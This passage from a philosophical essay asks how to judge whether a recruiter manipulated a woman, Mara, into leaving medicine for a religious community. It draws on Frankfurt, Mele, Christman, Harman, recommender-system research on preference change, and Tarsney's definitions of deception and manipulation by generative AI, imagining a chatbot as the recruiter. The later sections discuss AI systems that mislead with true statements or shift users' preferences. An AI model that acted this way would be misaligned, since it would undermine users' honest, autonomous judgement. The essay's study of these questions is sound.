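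Smith's more ambitious solution was that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, so it wouldn't matter which Mara the assessor idealised. Sobel argued against this kind of convergence in 1999. Railton, more modestly, thought that small changes in belief have fairly definite effects on what someone wants, so a long series of them might lead to the fully informed self. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton called a big "if". Mara may end up wanting different things depending on whether she reads the community's scriptures before or after she meets its unhappy former members.

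### Comparing whole lives

An adviser for Mara has to compare life as a doctor with life in the community. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, and much of the argument concerns comparisons like this. According to a summary by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong, the argument is that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has been a surgeon for forty years can't enter the community as a newcomer would.

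The most plausible repair is amnesia. The adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering forty years of prayer alongside forty years of surgery is very different from having lived them. The process might also drive the adviser mad. And an adviser who has known much better lives might conclude that an ordinary person would be better off dead, much as we might think of ourselves after severe brain damage.

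Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995 with a shorter argument, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. Unlike choosing peach ice cream over liquorice, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either. Noggle credits David Velleman with a related worry, that after a large enough change there may be no fact about what the person would want. Noggle compares this to guessing what one would want after a lobotomy.

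Norlin thinks that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. The writer gwern makes a stronger reply in *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the responses to it. He objects that the argument assumes the adviser must never err, a standard that hardly any method of judgment could meet. In another response, Stephen Campbell proposes that the adviser compare lives two at a time and settle for a ranking that is accurate but not precise. Anton Tupa holds that an adviser can know what a life is like without adopting the outlook of the person living it.

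A roughly reliable adviser seems good enough for many choices, but is poorly suited to Mara's, because the two lives are very different and the recruiter and her old colleagues disagree about which outlook is the right one for judging those lives. If Tupa is right, an adviser can know what prayer is like for a believer and still not know how much that experience should count.

crazy88 and the co-author propose a committee. They would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade in a parliament. No member has to live every life, so the amnesia is unnecessary. Still, no member can compare their own life with all the others from experience, and somebody has to fill the seats. The proposal's authors admit that members chosen at random might mostly be mad, the same trouble that averaging over possible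 selves ran into. The selection problem then reappears as a dispute over membership.

### Why Mara should listen

Mara might not care what even a flawless adviser thinks. Mark Johnston pointed out in 1989 that someone who hears that an ideal observer values things differently can reply "So what?" without contempt for reason. This is the authority problem, and it grows as the two selves become more different. Noggle imagines futures in which he has become a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. A fully neutral adviser would have to consult both, yet Noggle doesn't share the neo-Nazi's concerns and would be horrified to learn that he was going to become one.

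Rosati makes the same point with a less shocking case. A tactless woman keeps telling her friends their faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, the imagined self who advises her needs empathy that the woman lacks, and the woman may then not care what that self wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imagined self who loves chocolate recommends it.

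Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, turns this into a trilemma about knowing what the adviser would say. David is miserable in a foreign city, and there is a music festival near his flat. If we predict the advice from David's present love of music, his actual desires determine the answer. If we predict it from an idealised David's love of music, it isn't clear why that should matter to a David who feels nothing when he hears music. If we can't predict it at all, Zhuang suspects that the theory is circular, because what is good for David then depends on what David thinks is good for him.

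These examples prove less than they seem to. Sobel mentions someone who has never wanted pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Eating some would surely be good for them. David is in the same position if he would enjoy the festival once he got there. The actual person would be the one who benefits, which isn't true in the pie example. Sarch (2010) goes further and rejects all five of Rosati's arguments for the view that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it.

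Rosati also complains that the theory identifies people with their current motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies that people's ideals are among their motives. This gives a different self's endorsement some weight if that self is the one the person hopes to become. If Mara had always admired people who give up everything for their faith, a devout Mara's endorsement would reflect one of Mara's own ideals. But the recruiter may have planted that ideal, in which case the endorsement would reflect the recruiter's influence.

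Noggle's solution is to limit how far the adviser may differ from the person. He treats a person's beliefs and desires as a web. A few convictions and projects are at the centre, with the rest built around them, and passing wants and ordinary factual beliefs are at the edge. The adviser may correct the edge but must leave the centre alone, so the answer still comes from concerns the person has. Noggle admits that no sharp line separates the two. Questions about what is good for someone blend into questions about what sort of person to be.

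This limit is sensible for everyday manipulation, since a guilt trip doesn't change the centre of a person's web. But the recruiter may have changed the centre of Mara's. If the assessor preserves the centre as it is in July, the adviser protects whatever the recruiter put there. If the assessor uses the centre as it was in January, the judge is the earlier Mara with better information. We can't use Noggle's rule to choose between them, because it is a rule for how to respect a self once we know which one to respect.

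It may be a mistake to treat the distant self as a judge. crazy88 and the co-author observe that many of these objections apply to theories on which the adviser's word *makes* something good, and are weaker if the adviser only helps us find out what is good. Railton, too, says that facts about Lonnie's condition give him an interest in clear fluids, and that the wishes of Lonnie-Plus merely reflect it. On this reading, a sceptical Mara is a witness. She might notice that the recruiter was warm only when Mara obeyed, and the actual Mara could check this against her messages. The pattern in the messages would persuade her, so she would not need to defer to the other Mara, and it would hardly matter if the witness were an observant friend instead.

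### When the choice changes the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why even the actual Mara may be a poor judge of a life she hasn't tried. Some experiences teach people things they can't learn any other way and also change what they care about most. Paul's favourite example is becoming a vampire. Friends who have done it say they would never go back, but they are judging as vampires, and a human can't imagine what that life is like. Parenthood and religious conversion may be like this. In January Mara can't know what belonging to the community will be like for her, and by the time she knows, she will have different values.

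Giving the evaluating self different values doesn't solve this problem. Like the January Mara, a worldly Mara who has never lived in the community doesn't know what life there is like. A devout Mara who has lived there does know, but she has been through the same transformation that put the actual Mara's approval in doubt.

Paul suggests that people can make such a choice rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. In the recruiter's case, the assessor would then ask whether Mara knew she was choosing an experience that would change who she was, and wanted that, rather than predict whether she would be happy. If the recruiter told her she was only coming for a quiet weekend, she never had the chance to make that choice.

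Pettigrew would let the changing selves share the decision. The weighted average from the adoption examples can include past selves as well as present and future ones, since a past self may have made sacrifices for a project that the present self could drop. It counts only selves who exist at some time in the life under consideration, which excludes the sceptical Mara who never existed. This is a principled answer to the selection problem because every self it counts is a stage of one person's life.

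Suppose the weights are one fifth for the schoolgirl who studied every summer to get into medical school and two fifths each for the January Mara and the later one. They value a medical life at 12, 10 and 10, which gives ⅕ × 12 + ⅖ × 10 + ⅖ × 10 = 10.4. They value life in the community at 2, 4 and 14, where the 14 comes from a Mara who has joined. That gives ⅕ × 2 + ⅖ × 4 + ⅖ × 14 = 7.6, so the medical life scores higher.

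The result assumes that all these numbers are on the same scale. If every number for the Mara who joined were doubled, she would rank her options exactly as before, but life in the community would now score 13.2 and win. The same problem arises when an assessor compares the strength of two people's feelings, but here it arises within one life. Sobel's 1994 argument included a version of it. A person's outlook changes over time, so there will be a fully informed adviser for each stage, and when they disagree it isn't clear how to trade one off against another. It is also hard to choose the weights. And as in the adoption case, the self that the influence created helps decide whether the influence is endorsed.

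### Judging the change itself

Consulting another self is appealing largely because outside influence seems to deserve special suspicion. Some philosophers defend this suspicion. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we should stay out of our friends' transformative choices unless they ask our advice, because they have a right to make themselves. In a well-known example from 1973, Thomas Hill describes a wife who is happy to want whatever her husband wants. It is natural to think that something is wrong with her preferences because of where they came from.

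A rival view is that people should scrutinise a dramatic change in themselves on its merits, whether it began inside or outside them. Supporters doubt that anyone can reliably tell the two sources apart. A value that feels deeply one's own may have been absorbed in childhood, before one was old enough to notice, while an influence that arrives at thirty is conspicuous because it comes fast. Supporters also think that someone who resists all outside influence will miss a good deal, since close friendships change people. They would say that Hill's wife is badly influenced by her husband and has too few other influences. Friends who wanted something better for her might do more good than an effort to find her true preferences.

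For Mara, this replaces an imaginary judge with questions that an assessor can investigate, such as whether she can leave the community or argue with its leaders, whether she still sees her parents, and whether her work there is worth doing. Mortimer offers some support on different grounds, arguing that other people are literally part of the self. On that view, Hana can decide authentically by talking things through with friends and trusted members of her community and then making the final decision. Mara also had such talks, for six months, so Mortimer's proposal helps her only if someone can tell whether the recruiter was one of the people she could trust or was cutting her off from them.

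But manipulation can bring about a good change, as when the teacher tricked a student into a valuable class. If the assessor finds that the community is kind and that Mara flourishes there, that settles whether she should stay, but not what to think of the recruiter. Supporters of the view can extend it by judging the recruiter's conduct on its merits too. Going silent for a week whenever Mara mentioned her patients was a rotten way to treat her, whatever the outcome.

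That judgement is hard to fault. It depends on the assessor's standards for how people should treat one another, not on what any version of Mara would say, and people disagree about those standards in less obvious cases. The actual Mara also has little influence on it. If she learned everything about the silences and said she didn't mind them, the assessor would have no particular reason to change the verdict.

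## Reflective endorsement, and how manipulation can corrupt it

Reflective endorsement relies on the judgement of the actual Mara again, even though the recruiter may have shaped it. How much this weakens the test depends on what the assessor asks her to endorse. Under the best-known theory, the assessor asks about the desire itself, here her desire to live in the community. Other philosophers ask about the history that gave her the desire. A more recent proposal, from research on AI, is to ask people in advance which methods of influence they accept.

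### Endorsing the desire

Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of endorsing a desire in a 1971 paper, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, or not to do it. People also have desires about their desires, which Frankfurt calls second-order. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to act on the craving. More often, people want a particular desire to determine what they do, as when someone at a desk wants to act on the desire to concentrate. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and thinks that a creature without any would not be a person.

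He illustrates this with two addicts, who both take the drug whenever they crave it. One hates the craving and fights it every time. This addict identifies with his desire to abstain, making it more truly his own, and withdraws from the craving. He can then meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though that force is one of his own desires. The other addict doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", and puts animals and very young children in the same class.

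Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, says that people can identify with a desire, or accept it as their own, with either approval or weary resignation, and that they usually do so without noticing. As a more dramatic example of rejecting a desire, he imagines having a sudden urge to kill his beloved son. The urge is real, but he recoils from it, so in his view it gives him no reason to kill him, not even a weak one.

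On this account, an assessor asks Mara whether she wants to be moved by her desire for life in the community. The question can expose some manipulation. If the recruiter had got her to sign up in a single evening by playing on a need for approval that she despises in herself, she would disown that need the next day, as the target of a guilt trip might. But Mara likes being someone who wants a life of prayer, so she passes the test. She would also pass if the recruiter had spent six months getting her to like being that person.

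The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a purer version of the problem, which *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells. Beth is an exceptionally kind person who worked for years to overcome the selfishness of her teens. Chuck is cruel, and worked just as deliberately to get rid of his scruples. While Beth sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, but leaves her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, George, whom she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, so she reflects on it. She finds that it fits her values perfectly, concludes that morality is a system for weaklings, wants the desire to move her to act, and kills George.

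In this case of global manipulation, the psychologists have installed the second-order desire along with the first-order one. Beth therefore identifies fully with a desire that would have appalled her the evening before. Watson raises the same worry about the citizens in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, who may have exactly the desires they want to have because the state conditions them to love the lives it assigns them.

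### Does it matter how Beth got that way?

Frankfurt doesn't regard cases like Beth's as counterexamples. Frankfurt had already allowed in the 1971 paper that somebody else might be responsible for a person's having free will. In a later reply to critics, which Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt says that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as responsibility goes. The only further requirement is that the desire fits reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind. Frankfurt's reasoning is that nobody designs their own life from scratch, and that people become responsible for their characters by accepting them as their own, whether or not they produced them.

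Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that everyone starts life with a character they had no control over. If acting from such a character ruled out freedom, nobody could ever begin to act freely. Cyr finds the same thought in a short story by Greg Egan. Brain damage has left a man called Mark unable to feel pleasure, and a doctor repairs his brain with an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Mark can now adjust his own tastes, and he uses this ability to fall in love with a woman who visits the bookshop where he works. He worries that the choice isn't really his, but eventually decides that everyone has to make a life out of what they got from their ancestors and by chance.

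The argument works better for Mark, who agreed to the operation, than for Beth. The psychologists acted without Beth's consent and destroyed the character she had developed over years.

Mele thinks that this matters. Chuck and Beth now share the same values, yet many readers blame Chuck for what he does and hesitate to blame Beth. If these readers are right, we can't tell whether someone is responsible just by examining their present state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* calls theories internalist if they consider only that state, and externalist if they also consider its causes. Mele, an externalist, argues that a person is not responsible for an action when four things are true:

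- For years, the person's values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- The person was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, to which the person didn't consent and for which they aren't responsible, suddenly and radically changed the values and made the action attractive.
- The person now either can't bring themselves to act otherwise, or could do so only because of other new values that came from the same manipulation.

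These conditions describe a history that a responsible person must not have. Mele doesn't claim that a responsible person must have a particular kind of history, because he can't rule out a being who comes into existence fully formed and is responsible for its first act.

Mara's history differs from the kind Mele describes. The recruiter took six months, not one night, and her old values never made religious life unthinkable. This doesn't clear the recruiter, since there may be other ways to lose responsibility. More importantly, Mele's third condition uses the word "manipulation" without defining it. He can do this because nobody doubts that erasing a sleeping woman's values is manipulation, but in Mara's case we are trying to find out whether the recruiter's talks were manipulation.

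The debate also concerns a slightly different question from ours. Philosophers use Beth's case to ask whether she is responsible for the killing, while a test for manipulation is meant to identify what was wrong with the influence on her. A person can be manipulated and still be responsible for what she does, or lack responsibility without having been manipulated. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe Natalie, a kind woman whom an electromagnetic storm changes overnight in the same way the psychologists changed Beth. Anyone who excuses Beth will probably excuse Natalie too, although nobody has manipulated her.

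By contrast, Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that it is reasonable to blame Beth. She knows what she is doing to her victim and gives no weight to the victim's interests. Blame is a response to this kind of ill will, and Beth's ill will is real wherever it came from. Talbert may be right, but the psychologists still did something terrible to her. A desire can be fully someone's own, and she can deserve blame for acting on it, even if another person had no right to implant it.

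So Frankfurt can be right about responsibility even if identification doesn't work as a test for manipulation. De Marco and Cyr report that some philosophers defend his side by pointing to real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, whose values change radically in ways they neither foresee nor control. We generally hold such people responsible for what they do next. By the same standard, Mara is responsible for leaving medicine and for whatever she owes the colleagues she left short-staffed, but the recruiter may still have manipulated her.

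### The regress of endorsements

An assessor can't rule out installed endorsements by asking for a higher-level one. If the recruiter could have produced Mara's approval of her desire, the recruiter could also have produced her approval of that approval. The assessor would then need a further endorsement, which would raise the same doubt, and so on.

Watson thinks that higher-order desires are simply more desires, with no special authority over the others unless the person also identifies with them. Frankfurt had hoped to explain identification by means of higher-order desires, but on Watson's view those desires get their authority from identification.

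Frankfurt first answered that a person can stop the series by making a decisive commitment to a desire. That commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels (quoted in Talbert). Watson replied in 1975 that this was arbitrary, because it amounts to forbidding further questions. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that the idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

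Frankfurt's next attempt to stop the regress was better. He gave the example of someone who adds up a column of figures, checks it and gets the same total. They can reasonably stop there, confident that further checks would give the same result. He later explained identification as satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness and doesn't wish their desires were different. Satisfaction is the absence of resistance, so it doesn't require another act of approval at a higher level. Peeters holds that both of Frankfurt's attempts to answer Watson stop the regress but fail to explain what makes someone a person.

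Neither helps with manipulation, however. Rechecking a sum is reassuring only if nobody has tampered with how you add. Beth could examine her desire to kill George a hundred times and be fully satisfied with it each time, because the psychologists manipulated her so thoroughly. Mara might be equally untroubled, either because the life suits her or because the recruiter taught her to stop questioning it.

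### Endorsing the history

Gerald Dworkin, writing in the 1970s and 1980s, added a requirement about how the endorsement arose. He held that autonomous people identify with their desires and do so with "procedural independence", meaning that whatever led them to identify with those desires did not undermine their ability to reflect. He contrasted people influenced by hypnosis or deception with people who respond to true information and rational inquiry. Beth lacks procedural independence, since she now judges her desires by values that the psychologists chose.

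In Mara's case, the requirement rightly directs attention to the talks. If the recruiter lied about hospital life, Mara came to identify with her new desire partly because she was deceived. It is harder to say whether a week of silence undermines someone's ability to reflect or merely hurts their feelings. An assessor has to decide which influences damage reflection and which improve it, which is nearly the same as deciding which are manipulative. Mara's own opinion of what happened to her does not affect that decision.

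Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* argues that a person is autonomous with respect to a trait only if they would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. In one example, a woman is devoted to revolutionary politics only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disown her politics on learning this, her autonomy is in question.

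Alienation here is stronger than mild regret. An alienated person feels negatively about the trait, is no longer fully motivated by it, experiences it as an outside constraint, and wants to get rid of it or at least resist its effects. Christman requires the absence of alienation partly because requiring wholehearted identification would be too demanding. Most people have inner conflicts, and someone can live with a trait with ironic acceptance, without celebrating it or wanting to be rid of it.

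Christman also separates how a person feels about a trait from how they feel about its history. People can think their parents were too strict and still accept how they themselves turned out. Suppose the assessor shows Mara her old messages, and she notices for the first time that every mention of her patients led to a week of silence. If the chapel now makes her feel used and she can hardly bring herself to go, her devotion fails Christman's condition. If she is furious with the recruiter but loves the life as much as before, it passes, and the devotion seems to be her own. But passing doesn't settle whether the recruiter manipulated her. To find that out, the assessor has to ask how she feels about the history itself, which Christman sets aside.

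#### The self who would reflect

For Christman, Mara's autonomy with respect to her devotion depends on how she would feel about it if she considered it in light of its history, so the test again relies on a hypothetical version of her. She doesn't need to have reflected already, but being able to reflect isn't enough, because someone who could examine a trait and would reject it, but never does, is not autonomous with respect to that trait.

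This self is much closer to the actual Mara than the selves in the previous tests. She has the same memories, friends and morning prayers, and differs only in having thought about one more fact. Her task is also modest, because Christman asks people to examine their traits one at a time rather than step outside their whole personality. An assessor can often run this test on the actual Mara just by showing her the messages.

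The gap widens once the manipulation affects how Mara reflects. Christman stipulates that the imagined reflection must be free of factors that guarantee a particular result, such as intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, or an education that leaves people little chance to raise questions. This prevents a regress, because the reflection needs suitable conditions and not a further endorsement. But it also changes who is reflecting. If the silences have taught Mara to panic whenever she has doubts, the assessor must ask what a Mara who doesn't panic would endorse. If the community has taught her to treat doubt as a temptation, the assessor may have to remove that belief too. The more thoroughly the recruiter has manipulated her, the more the assessor has to remove before the imagined Mara can judge, and the less she resembles the Mara now living in the community.

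If Beth found out about the psychologists, she might be delighted that they had cured her of her conscience. Christman can exclude her approval only by counting her new values as a distortion, on the grounds that they guarantee it. But everyone's values strongly influence what they think of their own past. A kind person who looks back on a loving childhood is also almost certain to approve of it. Beth's case is different because the psychologists implanted her values overnight without asking her, and we knew that before consulting her.

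There are also reasons to doubt what reflection reveals. Christman discusses the critics' complaint that reflection can damage what it examines. Someone who announces at breakfast that they have been reconsidering their marriage will unsettle their partner even if they have decided to stay, and people can unsettle their own commitments in the same way. People can also reach the wrong conclusion when they reflect. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude falls in love with his cousin Sue while still married to someone else. When he thinks about his feelings, he tells himself that they are only friendly concern, although his cold sweats at the thought of losing her are better evidence of what he feels.

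An assessor therefore can't treat alienation as proof of manipulation either. Mara's history can be told as a series of tactics or as the story of a clumsy friend who sulked when he felt hurt, and she may react very differently to each. The interview also influences her, and a hostile interviewer could make almost any convert or spouse feel used.

### Being glad afterwards

A simpler test would ask only whether Mara is glad she joined, and she is. She could even have predicted this. If the recruiter had told her in January that she would be glad, he would have been right.

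Such reasoning, the subject of a 2009 paper by Elizabeth Harman, is often good. Someone deciding whether to work or go to the cinema may realise that tomorrow they will be glad they worked, and rightly take this as a reason to work. But suppose a teenager is wondering whether to have a baby now or wait until she is older. If she has the baby now, she will love it and be glad she didn't wait, because this particular child would not otherwise have existed. Her gladness will be entirely reasonable, but it doesn't follow that she should have a baby now.

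Harman describes a similar case in which parents must decide whether to let doctors cure their baby's deafness. If they refuse, they will one day love a person whose character and friendships have been greatly shaped by being deaf. The parents may then reasonably be glad they refused, but this doesn't justify refusing. People can reasonably prefer their actual life, and the people in it, to an alternative that would have been better, because they are attached to the life they have.

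Later approval can therefore mislead even when a person is well informed and nobody has manipulated them, because it can make sense for them to be glad about something that shouldn't have happened. Someone who becomes a parent gains a reason to be glad that didn't exist when they made the choice. Gladness is better evidence in the cinema case, because there it mostly reflects what was already true about the evening's options.

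The assessor should therefore find out why Mara is glad. If she says hospital work was making her ill and she sleeps properly now, she is reporting something that was relevant in January. If she says she can't imagine life without the friends she has made, that is probably true, but she might have said the same about any group she had lived with.

The same contrast comes up in discussions of the Alignment Research Center's report. Because an AI can win people's approval by changing them, it is safer for them to judge the predicted results before it acts. But when a predicted future is too strange for them to evaluate, they may be tempted to check whether its inhabitants seem happy, which again relies on how people feel afterward. The January Mara could make the same mistake if, knowing little about the community, she asked its members whether they were glad they had joined.

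### Agreeing to methods in advance

Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. He knows the song will change what he wants, and decides beforehand which of his wishes should count.

People can take a similar stand on how others may influence them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the term "preference-change preference" for a preference about how one's preferences form. They hold that how someone came to have their preferences matters, as well as whether they like having them. A person might welcome changes from study or travel but object to changes from subliminal messages or addiction.

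Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to the programs that choose what people see online. Some researchers would have such a program choose content according to what the user would have liked if they had never used it. Others would penalise it for changing the user in ways that randomly selected content would not. Both proposals compare the user with a version of them that the program has not influenced. Ashton and Franklin object that this comparison can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Their example is that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out on good food. A program that led him to like mushrooms would help him, and one that kept his tastes the same might trap him with a dislike he wants to lose.

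They suggest that the program should predict how an item will change the user and ask permission before showing it. Film classification already warns people about a film's contents before they watch it, though not about its effect on them. The program could also tell users what it has inferred about their tastes. Someone who watched several 1970s musicals might reply that this was a passing mood and that they don't want any more.

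An honest recruiter could have asked Mara the same sort of question in January: "If we keep talking like this, you may lose interest in medicine. Do you want to go on?" This standard is demanding because people rarely know how a friendship will change someone. But the question would have given her a say while she still had the values she was about to lose. Her answer would also have been about the talks rather than how she expected to feel at the end.

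Suppose that after a bad relationship, without anyone asking, Mara promised herself never again to let anyone use silence to make her give in. The recruiter's silences then break her own rule about the method, which she made before they met. This is stronger evidence than her desires or her gladness, and the assessor doesn't have to invent another Mara to get it. It also fits what people often say when they discover that someone has manipulated them, that they never agreed to be treated like that.

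#### When the rules change

By April, Mara may have dropped her rule and come to believe that silence is how a spiritual guide teaches patience. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that their proposal has this weakness, since a program could first change what users think about being changed, and then change everything else with their permission. They don't know how easy this would be, but they think preferences about preferences are more stable than everyday ones. Walking past a fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change even that. Six months of intimate conversation seems, like the illness, able to change these more stable preferences.

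One could require any change to the rules to follow the rules in force at the time. The recruiter could then not use silence to talk Mara out of her objection to silence. But the rules Mara held in January could also block any later change. If she had thought hard about silence on her own and come to see it differently, few people would hold her to the old rule. Whether a change of rule was legitimate depends on how it came about, so the assessor again has to judge the history.

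Earlier experiences shaped the January rules too. A child whose parents sulk for days, as Mara's did, may conclude that people who love you go quiet when you disappoint them. Her rules might then permit what the recruiter did, and the assessor would clear him because her parents had already used the same tactic on her.

How people judge their own preferences also depends on preferences of this kind. Franklin and colleagues point out that philosophers who ask what someone would want with full information, calm reflection and enough time are already assuming that the person would like to decide that way. Some people feel they discover what they really want in the more emotional parts of their lives. If Mara had said in January that she would never make a major decision without praying about it, an assessor who took her into a quiet room with a list of pros and cons would be ignoring one of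 her own rules.

#### Methods nobody thought of

Rules like Mara's cover only tactics that a person has encountered or can imagine. If she banned silence, lies and flattery, a clever recruiter would find another tactic. Her rules would also miss a ten-second advertisement that leads to a lifelong love of paperclips, because nobody would have thought to ban it.

The Alignment Research Center's approach allows only the influences that people specifically want. It therefore excludes any method of manipulation that nobody foresaw, without anyone having to understand how the method works. But it also excludes good influences that people didn't foresee, such as a chance meeting that would have led to a better life.

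It is also hard to describe the wanted influences precisely. If Mara had listed "long talks with people who care about me", she would have allowed the recruiter's influence. "Talks with people who want nothing from me" would have excluded him, but also most of her friends and anyone who hoped to change her mind about politics. People form their views largely by arguing with others, many of whom are competing for their support. They may want this to continue without being able to say which parts they would allow.

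Nobody would have to write a list that lasts a lifetime, because each self would hand over to a slightly later one that it trusts. Supporters admit the process is a bit frightening, but doubt that it is worse than how people already guide themselves from year to year, using their own judgement.

Short steps make each judgement easier, because in January Mara can picture her February self far better than her July self. But in February she would have to notice that the recruiter had begun to affect which people she trusted, while the change was still small and she was enjoying the talks. If she missed it, she would already be slightly changed when she approved the next step, from February to March.

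## Endorsement with full information and time to think

Mara would be more likely to notice a change in herself if she had more to go on than her own impressions. Someone could give her everything on public record about the community, favourable or not, and leave her alone with it for a month. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) turns this idea into a standard for what AI systems tell people. Roughly, a statement misleads people if it moves them away from what they would endorse after seeing the relevant information and having enough time to think. The final version, published in *Philosophical Studies* (Tarsney, 2025), uses the same standard. Tarsney writes about language models, so suppose again that Mara's recruiter is a chatbot.

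### What the definition has to do

Tarsney wants new definitions because the usual ones don't fit AI well. Philosophers traditionally hold that deceiving someone requires intending to give them a false belief. When a language model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the model may have no intentions, and nobody at the company that built it meant to slander anyone. Ordinary norms also tolerate mild dishonesty, such as a car maker advertising its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. People have learned to expect this of each other, but an AI could do it to millions of people at once, with a different message for each.

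One of Tarsney's three requirements is that the definition cover more than false statements, because people can mislead with true ones. A politician who knows that everyone will pay more tax can say that "some people" may have to. A news channel can report only real crimes and still give its viewers a very wrong idea of who commits them. Owain Evans and colleagues had proposed that AI systems should avoid falsehoods they ought to have recognised. They suggested that users could catch subtler tricks by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an impartial auditor would call the last answer misleading. Tarsney replies that people who see an advertisement usually can't ask it anything, and that a capable system might win enough trust to stop them asking.

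The definition should also not depend on claims about the speaker's mind. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and even if these systems do, it is hard to find out which ones. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever it believes or intends.

The standard should come from the person who receives the statement. If deception meant leading people away from what the evidence supports, an AI could conceal the side effects of vaccines to bring people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, and this would not count as deception. Similarly, an AI could exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise without manipulating anyone if manipulation meant leading people away from what is good for them. Somebody would also have to decide which beliefs are rational and which choices are good, and Tarsney expects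 that developers or their regulators would do this.

### The two definitions

People are in semi-ideal conditions for a question or a choice when two things are true. Someone has presented them with all the available information that bears on it, and they have had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, mostly in the form of records such as documents and videos. Philosophers usually imagine something grander, and these conditions fall short of it in four ways:

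- People see what is publicly available, which may be less than everything relevant.
- They have seen the information, but they may not have believed it or drawn the right conclusions from it.
- They may reason badly.
- Their time and other resources are limited.

Tarsney makes these concessions so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational Mara would think, so anyone who appeals to her can make up the answer.

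A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the recipient's beliefs further from the ones they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the recipient's behaviour further from what they would endorse in those conditions. Both definitions depend on what a statement tends to do, so a clear and accurate message doesn't become deceptive when one tired reader misunderstands it.

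The standard is weaker when a group is secretive, because it is limited to public information. If the chatbot tells Mara that the community runs a large clinic, and the official register lists no such clinic, a month with the records will correct her. But if nobody has ever written about the community's elderly founder, no amount of reading will show her whether he is gentle in private, as the chatbot claims.

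### Measuring the distance

For beliefs, Tarsney suggests comparing probabilities. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 0.3 probability that most people who join the community are still members ten years later, and that in semi-ideal conditions she would put it at 0.6. She starts out 0.3 away from her informed view. If the chatbot describes some contented older members and she moves to 0.5, she is only 0.1 away, so the description isn't deceptive. If the chatbot dwells on people who left and she drops to 0.2, she is 0.4 away, so the description is deceptive even if every story in it is true. A description so glowing that she moves to 0.95 is also deceptive, because although she moved in the right direction, she is now 0.35 above her informed view.

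By this arithmetic, the chatbot can exaggerate a good deal and still pass, as long as it leaves her below 0.9. The more wrong she was at the start, the more it can exaggerate. If she had started at 0.1, it could have made her completely certain, because she would have ended up 0.4 from her informed view instead of 0.5.

Tarsney says that one might use a standard measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Harms used to compare sets of values. Whether this helps depends on the direction of the comparison, because the divergence from one distribution to another differs from the divergence back. Measured from Mara's informed view, certainty is infinitely far away, because she would rule out something her informed self considers 40% likely, so the statement fails. Measured towards her informed view, certainty is 0.51 away and her starting point is 0.55 away, so the statement passes.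 The first direction seems better here, since a recruiter would most like to produce certainty.

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between choices, so Tarsney ranks them instead. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose a worse option than they would have chosen had the speaker not intervened. "Worse" means worse for them in their actual circumstances, as they would judge it from a semi-ideal vantage point. If Mara would otherwise have stayed in medicine, and her informed self would consider joining worse than staying, talking her into joining was manipulative.

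The rule gives only a pass or a fail, and it also faces the difficulties of choosing a baseline. If Mara was about to join another group that would have taken all her savings, the chatbot could lie to get her to join this one instead and still pass, as long as her informed self thought this one was less bad. The chatbot also passes if she would have joined anyway, as in the case of the second manipulator, even though its lies would still be deceptive about the questions they concern.

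### Why the informed self gives advice

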